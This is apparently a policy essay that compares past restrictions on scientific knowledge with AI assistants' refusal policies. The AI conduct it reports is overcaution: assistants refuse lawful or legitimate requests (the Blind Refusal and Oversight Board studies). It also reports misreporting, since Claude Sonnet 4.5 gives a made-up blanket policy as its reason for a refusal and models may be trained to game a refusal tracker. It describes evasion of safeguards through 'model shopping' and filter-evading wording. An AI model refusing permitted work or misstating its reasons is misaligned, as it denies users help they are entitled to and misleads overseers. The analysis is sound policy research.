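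In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used fake laboratory letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered plague bacteria by phone. No law stopped him from owning them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud instead. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes how the case led to the first select agent rules, which required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed microbes and toxins. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to several addresses, killing five people. Laws in 2001 and 2002 then extended registration to anyone who held a listed agent, required background checks, and barred some people altogether, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction.

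In a 2010 analysis, Dias and colleagues compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. By most measures the regulated fields grew. They produced more papers each year, more institutions took part and new scientists arrived, though many soon left. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. In the figures Morse reports, the striking change was in how much research a given sum bought.

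| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the regulated fields had lost only as much efficiency as *Klebsiella* research did, $1 million would have funded about 11 anthrax papers after 2002 instead of 3, and about 9 Ebola papers instead of 6.

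The anthrax figures don't fully support the headline of The Scientist's article about them, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Funding for these subjects rose steeply after the attacks, and a sudden increase in funding often means fewer papers per dollar. Morse adds that the studies may have shifted towards expensive animal experiments in high-security laboratories, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. He co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he has a reason to defend them, but these objections are fair. The rules probably raised costs, but nobody has isolated how much.

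Researchers in the field complained about paperwork and slow transfers, and in one survey about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent still agreed that these agents should be regulated. Such surveys can miss scientists who gave up the work because of the rules, and several prominent scientists announced that they were leaving for that reason.

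Anyone who counted only papers would have concluded that the laws did no harm. Paper counts could miss the harm from AI refusals in the same way. If better models make biologists more productive overall, the field's output will rise even while refusals slow some of its work.

As for preventing misuse, laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments. But the anthrax spores mailed in 2001 apparently came from a federal laboratory, and rules that keep outsiders away do little to stop someone who already has access. People with some training can also isolate many of the listed microbes from nature. The rules are most valuable for smallpox because it no longer circulates.

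### When mice became easier to get

Researchers have also studied what happens when a restriction is lifted. In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering mice for genetic research. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, reached agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee.

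*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) traced citations to the papers that introduced 2,171 strains of research mice. The agreements covered 130 of the strains. The others came from methods whose terms had not changed, so they served as the comparison.

| Citations to papers on the newly accessible mice | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| From senior scientists who had not cited the paper before | +38% |
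| From senior scientists who had | +13%, possibly chance |
| New subject keywords | +26% |
| Keywords already linked to that mouse | No clear change |

The effect on citations grew from 22 per cent in the first three years to 43 per cent later. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), the published version, found no fall in the creation of new mice, which is evidence against the worry that opening access will make inventors stop inventing.

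The old terms had mainly kept out newcomers and speculative projects. Laboratories already working with a mouse would pay to continue, but a laboratory with an odd idea that might lead nowhere would not. Verified access to AI may have a similar effect. A vaccine institute will fill in the forms, but a cancer biologist who wants to try an idea from virology for an afternoon probably won't. This loss would not show up in a study of how much established virologists publish.

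The study measures how much restricted access to the mice harmed science. The mice were not dangerous, so restricting them had no security benefit, and the study can't be used to estimate the security benefit of restricting dangerous knowledge.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The freelance journalist Howard Morland had pieced the article together from public sources. Goodale (1979) explained the government's unusual legal theory to lawyers in *'Born Classified'*. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information counted as secret from the start, so the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it.

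Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, blocked publication, first with a temporary order on 9 March and then with an injunction. *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe free speech, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". An AI company that sets a very low threshold for blocking biology questions reasons the same way. The weak point in both cases is that the size of the catastrophe matters only if the restriction makes it less likely.

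The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H Bomb Case*. Meanwhile, other people tried to find the secret themselves. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November.

Morland had collected scattered public facts and explained how they fit together, which is roughly what people now ask AI assistants to do. The government reasonably argued that the assembled explanation could be more useful than its parts. But a reader of the article still had no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guarded much more successfully than they guarded the idea.

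### Cryptography

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, shows that the same kind of control can succeed in one period and fail in another. During the war it was among the fields most affected by secrecy orders, and Gross mentions two patent applications for cryptographic inventions that stayed secret until 2000. Few people outside governments worked on codes then, but by the 1970s university researchers were inventing new ones, and banks and computer companies wanted to use them.

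In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, warned a professional society that discussing cryptography research at international meetings might break arms-export law. The researchers presented their work anyway. The next year the patent office put a secrecy order on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, but protests followed and it withdrew the order within months. A study group then proposed that researchers voluntarily send drafts to the NSA for comment. Some did, and public research continued to grow.

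The government kept its export controls longer. Into the 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a weapon, and American companies generally had to weaken the versions they sold abroad. But PGP, Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later printed its code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned the pages back into computers. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

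The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which was partly their purpose. They also left honest users less secure. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened "export" codes, which attackers could exploit to break into supposedly secure connections.

### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, two teams funded by the US government submitted papers on genetic changes that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) describes the dispute over publishing them. The government's biosecurity advisers recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and giving the full details only to scientists who needed them.

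Nobody had a system for doing that. Countries that supplied virus samples also expected to share in the benefits of the research, and an expert group at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, partly for these reasons. In April 2012 the advisers reversed their position and backed one paper unanimously and a revised version of the other by 12 votes to 6, citing revised manuscripts and a classified briefing. Both papers were published. Many flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted until January 2013.

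Government advice did not bind the journals. Scientific journals had voluntarily screened papers for security risks since 2003, but one journal's refusal can't stop another from publishing. Both H5N1 teams had submitted their papers abroad, the American team to a British journal and the Dutch team to an American one.

The dispute also came too late to do much good, because two teams already had the results. The NIH had paid for the research but did not realise how sensitive the results were until the teams were ready to publish. A new policy in 2012 moved the review earlier. The NIH checked 785 projects involving listed microbes and toxins and designated 10 for special precautions.

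### Why some controls held

| Control | Could people get the same thing elsewhere? | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime patents | Seldom, at least in public | Mostly, until the orders ended in 1945 |
| Select agents | Yes for many microbes, no for smallpox | No thefts reported from 2004 to 2010 |
| Hydrogen bomb article | Yes, from public documents | About half a year |
| Encryption | Yes, worldwide | Poorly for research, longer for commercial products |
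| H5N1 papers | Two teams already had results | A delay of some months |

The controls lasted longest where few other people had the knowledge or where it was useless without a scarce material. Neither was true of encryption. AI models fall somewhere in between. Few organisations have the computing power to train a leading model, but people can copy an open-weight model as easily as they copied the encryption program PGP. Someone who gets around restrictions on biology answers may still need a laboratory and a DNA supplier, just as someone who learned nuclear secrets still needed guarded uranium. Restrictions on hacking help have much less of this kind of backup, because an attacker needs little more than a computer.

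It also helps to target controls narrowly. The NIH review singled out about 1 project in 80, which left officials time to discuss precautions with each team. The select agent rules at first applied the same controls to every listed agent, and researchers studying the milder ones complained that this made legitimate work needlessly hard. The government eventually reserved its strictest security for 13 agents. Anthropic narrowed its controls on Claude Fable 5 more quickly, blocking nearly all biology at launch and exempting everyday questions two months later.

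An end date matters because the people in charge of a restriction have little reason to remove it. They may be blamed for a disaster if they lift it too early, but they will rarely hear about the inventions it prevented if they keep it too long. In 1951 Congress gave secrecy orders a one-year term and a right of appeal, though agencies could renew them. Between 2005 and 2015 the patent office issued about one order for every 5,000 applications, down from one in 25 in wartime. Peace explains much of that fall, so the 1951 changes explain at most part of it.

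These cases are few and differ in many ways. They make it reasonable to expect that easily copied knowledge will leak despite a broad restriction, but they can't show how quickly.

### Laws and company rules

Laws usually give scientists more chances to object than company policies do. Before the first select agent rules took effect, the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 of its members for comments, and officials adopted many of the suggestions. The law also requires a review of the select agent list every two years. *The Progressive* lost its first hearing, but the judge had to give reasons and the magazine could appeal. A biologist whom Claude refuses can complain to Anthropic, and Anthropic decides how to respond.

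Legal control is not always open or fair, though. Wartime inventors could not appeal, and the public could not check the classified briefing that helped change the advisers' minds about H5N1. Laws also tend to change slowly. The government's advisers recommended shortening or grading the select agent list in 2009, but the stricter rules for the top group did not arrive until 2012. A company can rewrite a classifier in weeks, although governments can act just as abruptly, as with the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026.

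The strongest argument for letting companies act without courts is that their refusals bind nobody else. An inventor under a secrecy order could go to prison for discussing the invention, while a scientist refused by one assistant can ask another or read a journal. That argument weakens as the alternatives disappear. DuPont, also a private company, could use its patents to set the terms for every academic who wanted the mice, whichever laboratory had made them.

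Individual researchers had little power to change DuPont's terms, but the NIH negotiated for all of them at once. A large research funder could try the same with AI companies by vouching for the scientists it funds. This would still leave out scientists without a grant, including many of the newcomers who gained most when the mice became easier to get.

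## Should assistants share one standard or keep different ones?

AI companies could agree on what their assistants refuse, or each could keep setting its own rules. Some people favor a shared standard because an attacker needs only one assistant to answer. Others prefer different standards because they worry that an honest user could be turned away by every assistant, and about what happens if the shared standard is wrong.

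### The case for one standard

An attacker who tries every assistant can get as much help as the most permissive capable one will give. Marshall and colleagues call this "model shopping" and point out that it takes no technical skill, only knowledge of which models exist. Switching models gains nothing once all the leading ones reliably refuse a kind of question, but until then the strict companies' refusals do little to stop the attacker.

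GPT-5.5 was the most permissive of four leading assistants in a July test. When Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were asked as well, the number of risky questions answered rose by only 9.3 per cent, and adding Claude Opus 4.8 did not raise it further. Someone with access to all four would therefore have lost no help if Anthropic had made Claude even stricter.

Companies have little incentive to tighten a rule alone. Suppose four companies with equally capable assistants would each lose $10 million a year by tightening a rule that prevents $100 million of harm a year, but only if all four adopt it. Adopting it together is worthwhile, since it costs $40 million in total. But a company that moves first loses $10 million and prevents no harm, and one that holds out may gain customers the others refuse. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out open-weight models, but it shows why supporters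 of a single standard want companies to act together or be required to by law.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes a broader argument for closing such gaps. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

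Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

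If Bostrom is right, refusals that stopped half of all attackers might do very little against a black-ball technology. Nobody knows how many people would have to misuse such a technology to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number is between one and 100,000, and is equally likely to fall within each of the five powers of ten in that range. Halving the number of willing people covers only 0.3 of one power of ten, so it lowers the risk by about 6 per cent. Bostrom estimates 5 or 10 per cent. The earlier example with ten attackers was more favourable to refusals because each attacker added the same amount to the risk.

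The hypothesis still offers only weak support for shared refusals in particular. Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can rediscover what a censor hides. For biology he suggests background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur experimenters, and a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone else. The only general protection he finds is extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. His example of such policing is to have everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones, though he doesn't recommend this and warns that it could protect despots. An agreement among a few AI companies would be a much smaller measure, and it would leave out most open-weight models. It might still buy time, which Bostrom thinks is worth having if defences can be ready before the danger arrives.

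Critics question the hypothesis itself. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and worries about relying too much on governance. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn. He argues that inventions don't come at random, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and find the dangerous branches in advance. He also thinks repression can create the people Bostrom fears. His example is a scientist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose persecution leads her to invite an alien invasion. A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's proposals. But the better people can identify the few dangerous branches of biology, the less reason companies have to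 restrict the whole field.

### The case for variety

Different standards most obviously help users who are wrongly refused, since another assistant may answer. They also help companies learn from each other. Google's apparent change to Gemini 3.1 Pro's filter, for example, made the model refuse many more risky biology questions but hardly any more harmless ones. Companies whose assistants refuse many harmless questions can now study that example, which they could not have done if every company had followed one rule since the spring.

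A mistake that every assistant makes is hard to notice. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar may have found one, which they report in *Blind Refusal* (2026). They generated 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule, most of them about rules they considered unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In one kind of request, a tenant wants to get around a housing policy that discriminates against families. Across 18 configurations from seven model families, the models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests about indefensible rules. Most responses discussed what was wrong with the rule, but the models often declined anyway.

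Developers did not need to agree with one another to produce this pattern. A user who tried three assistants and got three refusals might reasonably conclude that the request was improper. The result has limits. One AI model wrote the requests and another graded the answers, and some people will think an assistant should be cautious about rule-breaking even when the rule is bad. The average also doesn't show how often all the models refused the same request.

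Philosophical work on automated hiring suggests why scale matters morally. On one view, an employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason mainly harms its own business and does not wrong the applicant. But if every employer applies the same silly rule, the applicant loses access to a whole area of life. An exclusion that large needs a justification, and a stronger one the more complete the exclusion or the more important the opportunity. By this standard, it is easy to defend a shared refusal to explain how to make a pandemic virus, but harder to defend one that covers all of virology.

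In hiring, the proposed remedy is to choose at random among several equally accurate screening programs, so that no applicant is rejected everywhere. Random selection would work badly for dangerous questions, because a user could keep asking until an assistant answered.

A single standard also gives interested parties one place to apply pressure. Bostrom warns that a world government could likewise become a single point of failure if an ideology or special interest captured it. A body that set refusals for every leading assistant would have far less power, but it could make them all refuse a subject at once. Governments already take an interest in models' answers. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, aimed at companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Whoever decides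 what counts as distortion will have some influence over the answers, even with good intentions.

### Do restrictions spread beyond safety?

Free-speech groups have found that assistants restrict lawful opinion as well as dangerous knowledge. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compared chatbots' rules on misinformation and hate speech with international human rights standards and concluded that the rules fell short. Those standards don't directly bind private companies. The think tank's later *That Violates My Policies* (2025) notes that broad, vague rules had often led to undue restrictions, though some models had become more open by April 2025.

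The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) looked for government influence on models' responses. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies, including Meta. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The Board repeated each request five times and analysed 13,524 responses.

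| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or write satire endorsing it | 94% | 92% |

The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where criticising a foreign king is legal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and all five for one against the king of Thailand. It sometimes claimed that it did not make such material about any leader, yet it produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles.

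The Board could not determine the cause of these results, so they don't show that companies were obeying foreign governments. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. This counts against a simple legal explanation, because Taiwan has strong protection for free speech. The model may have learned to avoid anything that sounds politically sensitive, whatever the law is. Government influence on its training data may also have affected its answers. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on a separate study in which American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. The researchers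 found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

The Board's study is only indirect evidence about dual-use topics. It tested requests for things like protest flyers, not laboratory methods, and the Board switched off the cloud companies' extra safety filters, which do much of the blocking in biology. The study also tested the models only once, so it can't show that restrictions designed for weapons later spread to politics. It does show that models can restrict lawful speech without any published rule that explains the pattern.

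It also shows that variety among models can keep material available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 per cent of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 per cent, but Grok 4 Fast refused none, so someone with access to all ten models could always have got the flyer. The models were much more alike on violence, where eight of the ten refused at least 91 per cent of requests. Without any formal standard, the companies had roughly converged on how to handle the most dangerous requests, but not the rest.

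### A narrow common core

Companies could adopt that arrangement deliberately by all refusing a short list of catastrophic topics and each setting its own policy on everything else. The list could come from Marshall and colleagues' catastrophe set, because they want assistants to refuse those topics to everyone except researchers who test safeguards.

Suppose the four assistants in the earlier example add one shared filter. It catches 95 per cent of catastrophic requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones, a rate that is plausible only if the filter covers very little. Each company also keeps its own policy, which independently refuses 95 per cent of hazardous requests and 20 per cent of harmless ones.

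| Arrangement | Catastrophic requests that all four refuse | Harmless requests that all four refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate policies | 81% | 0.16% |
| One broad policy for all | 95% | 20% |
| Shared core plus separate policies | 99% | 1.2% |

The core works well against catastrophic requests because each one has to get past the shared filter and then at least one company's own policy. But wording that gets past one filter will often get past the others, so 99 per cent is too optimistic. Nearly all the harmless requests that nobody answers are blocked by the shared filter's own mistakes. If the core grew until the filter wrongly blocked 5 per cent of harmless requests, the last figure would rise to 5.2 per cent. A capable assistant that did not adopt the core would remove most of the protection, as the permissive fifth assistant did before.

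Somebody has to decide what belongs in the core. The companies know their models best but have commercial reasons to favour some restrictions over others. Governments have intelligence about attackers and the authority to make rules, but SecureBio describes officials improvising when Anthropic released Fable. Marshall and colleagues, who developed BioTIER's risk categories with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others, admit that experts' judgements about risk are partly subjective. A permanent panel would also need working virologists and teachers, who would notice if the core began to block ordinary work.

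The panel would need a way to remove topics from the list as well as add them. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening, then closing once people can afford good protection against the danger. The panel could therefore record the weakness that justifies each entry, such as a disease without a vaccine, and let the entry lapse when that weakness is gone. A fixed term for each entry would also help. If a panel adds five topics a year and never removes one, the list reaches 100 topics in 20 years. If every topic expires after two years and the panel renews half of them each time, the list settles at about 20.

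Some dangers may appear too quickly for a panel to respond in time. Bostrom argues that societies should consider building strong controls in advance and leaving them mostly unused, because nobody can build them in the days after a dangerous discovery. AI companies could set up a channel for adding an emergency entry within hours. Bostrom concedes that having such controls ready makes abuse more likely, so an emergency entry should expire within weeks unless the full panel confirms it.

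Errors in the core would be especially hard to find, because no leading assistant would answer the question and show that the answer was harmless. Marshall and colleagues accept that uniform safeguards can create shared blind spots, and recommend testing them with varied attacks and revising them regularly. Auditing real refusals would also help. If vetted specialists compared 300 randomly chosen refusals with what an unrestricted model would have answered and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent.

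### Keeping the rules honest

Publishing refusal rates is the easiest check. Marshall and colleagues designed their public tracker to show refusals of risky questions beside answers to harmless ones, so that a company can't look good by refusing everything or nothing. Companies could train their models to do well on the test, so the researchers held back some questions during development to detect this. Attackers could also use a public ranking to choose which assistant to try. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for this reason, with less detail for wider audiences where openness would add risk. Publishing refusal rates for harmless questions carries much less risk, so companies have little excuse for keeping those rates secret.

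Comparisons also need common methods. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Because it covers what a model can do, it would help a panel decide whether a topic is dangerous enough for the core, but not whether an assistant refuses too much.

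Independent testers can do more thorough tests if companies give them access. SecureBio asks for versions of new models without safety filters so that it can measure what someone could get by defeating the safeguards. It publishes some of its reports independently of the developers. But AI companies helped pay for the development of BioTIER. The researchers state that funders had no role in its content or analysis, though public funding would remove doubt about this.

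Users need to know why an assistant refused. The Oversight Board wants companies to give a clear notice when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and to publish how they respond to government requests. The company's system has to supply this notice, because models often give made-up reasons. In 2024, following the Board's earlier advice, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post at a government's request, so such notices are practical. For a dangerous question, the notice could name the rule without revealing which words triggered the filter.

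Users should be able to appeal a rule as well as a single refusal. A virologist might accept that the filter applied the list correctly but have good evidence that the entry behind the refusal is outdated. If the panel agreed, every company would have to change its filter.

Competition law limits what companies can agree on among themselves. American and European law generally allow shared technical and safety standards, but courts and regulators are suspicious when rivals agree to withhold something customers want. A safety motive is not a complete defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that the ban protected the public. An agreement to restrict a few topics with catastrophic risks, with published reasons and open membership, would probably be easier to defend than one to restrict most of biology.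 A law that set the core restrictions would avoid much of this problem but would be slower to change.

### Can a shared restriction be undone?

A company can loosen a classifier in a day, but some other restrictions are harder to reverse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that change a model's training or parameters so that it lacks the dangerous knowledge. Developers often do this by filtering the training data, which Marshall and colleagues recommend for the catastrophe set. Filtering is harder to bypass than a refusal, but reversing it may require retraining the model. If every leading company filtered out the same material, nobody could quickly test whether removing it had been a mistake.

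Restrictions also spread into other companies' products. The Oversight Board notes that businesses build their own tools on a few underlying models and may have difficulty overriding those models' refusals. A hospital's AI research assistant could keep a restriction long after the reason for it had gone, because nobody at the hospital knew it was there.

Competition and criticism can gradually weaken restrictions. In an article published by the free-speech group FIRE, The Future of Free Speech reports that chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of its prompts on controversial but legal topics in 2024, and about 25 per cent a year later. This drop may overstate how much restrictions loosened, because The Future of Free Speech also found modest evidence that models had begun to argue against some requests instead of refusing them.

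Restrictions on biology will probably erode more slowly than restrictions on political argument. Far more customers want to argue about politics than to engineer a virus, and no company wants to be linked to an epidemic. Open-weight models could defeat a restriction even if no company lifted it. Attackers would then have the answer, while hospitals and universities that use only approved assistants would still get a refusal.

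A shared standard could guard against this by requiring a review whenever an open-weight model matches the restricted ability. Testers would have to show that the open model's answers are as useful as the restricted ones, since a model that rarely refuses may still give poor answers. The restriction might stay in place if most attackers can't run the open model well, but the companies would have to justify it again.
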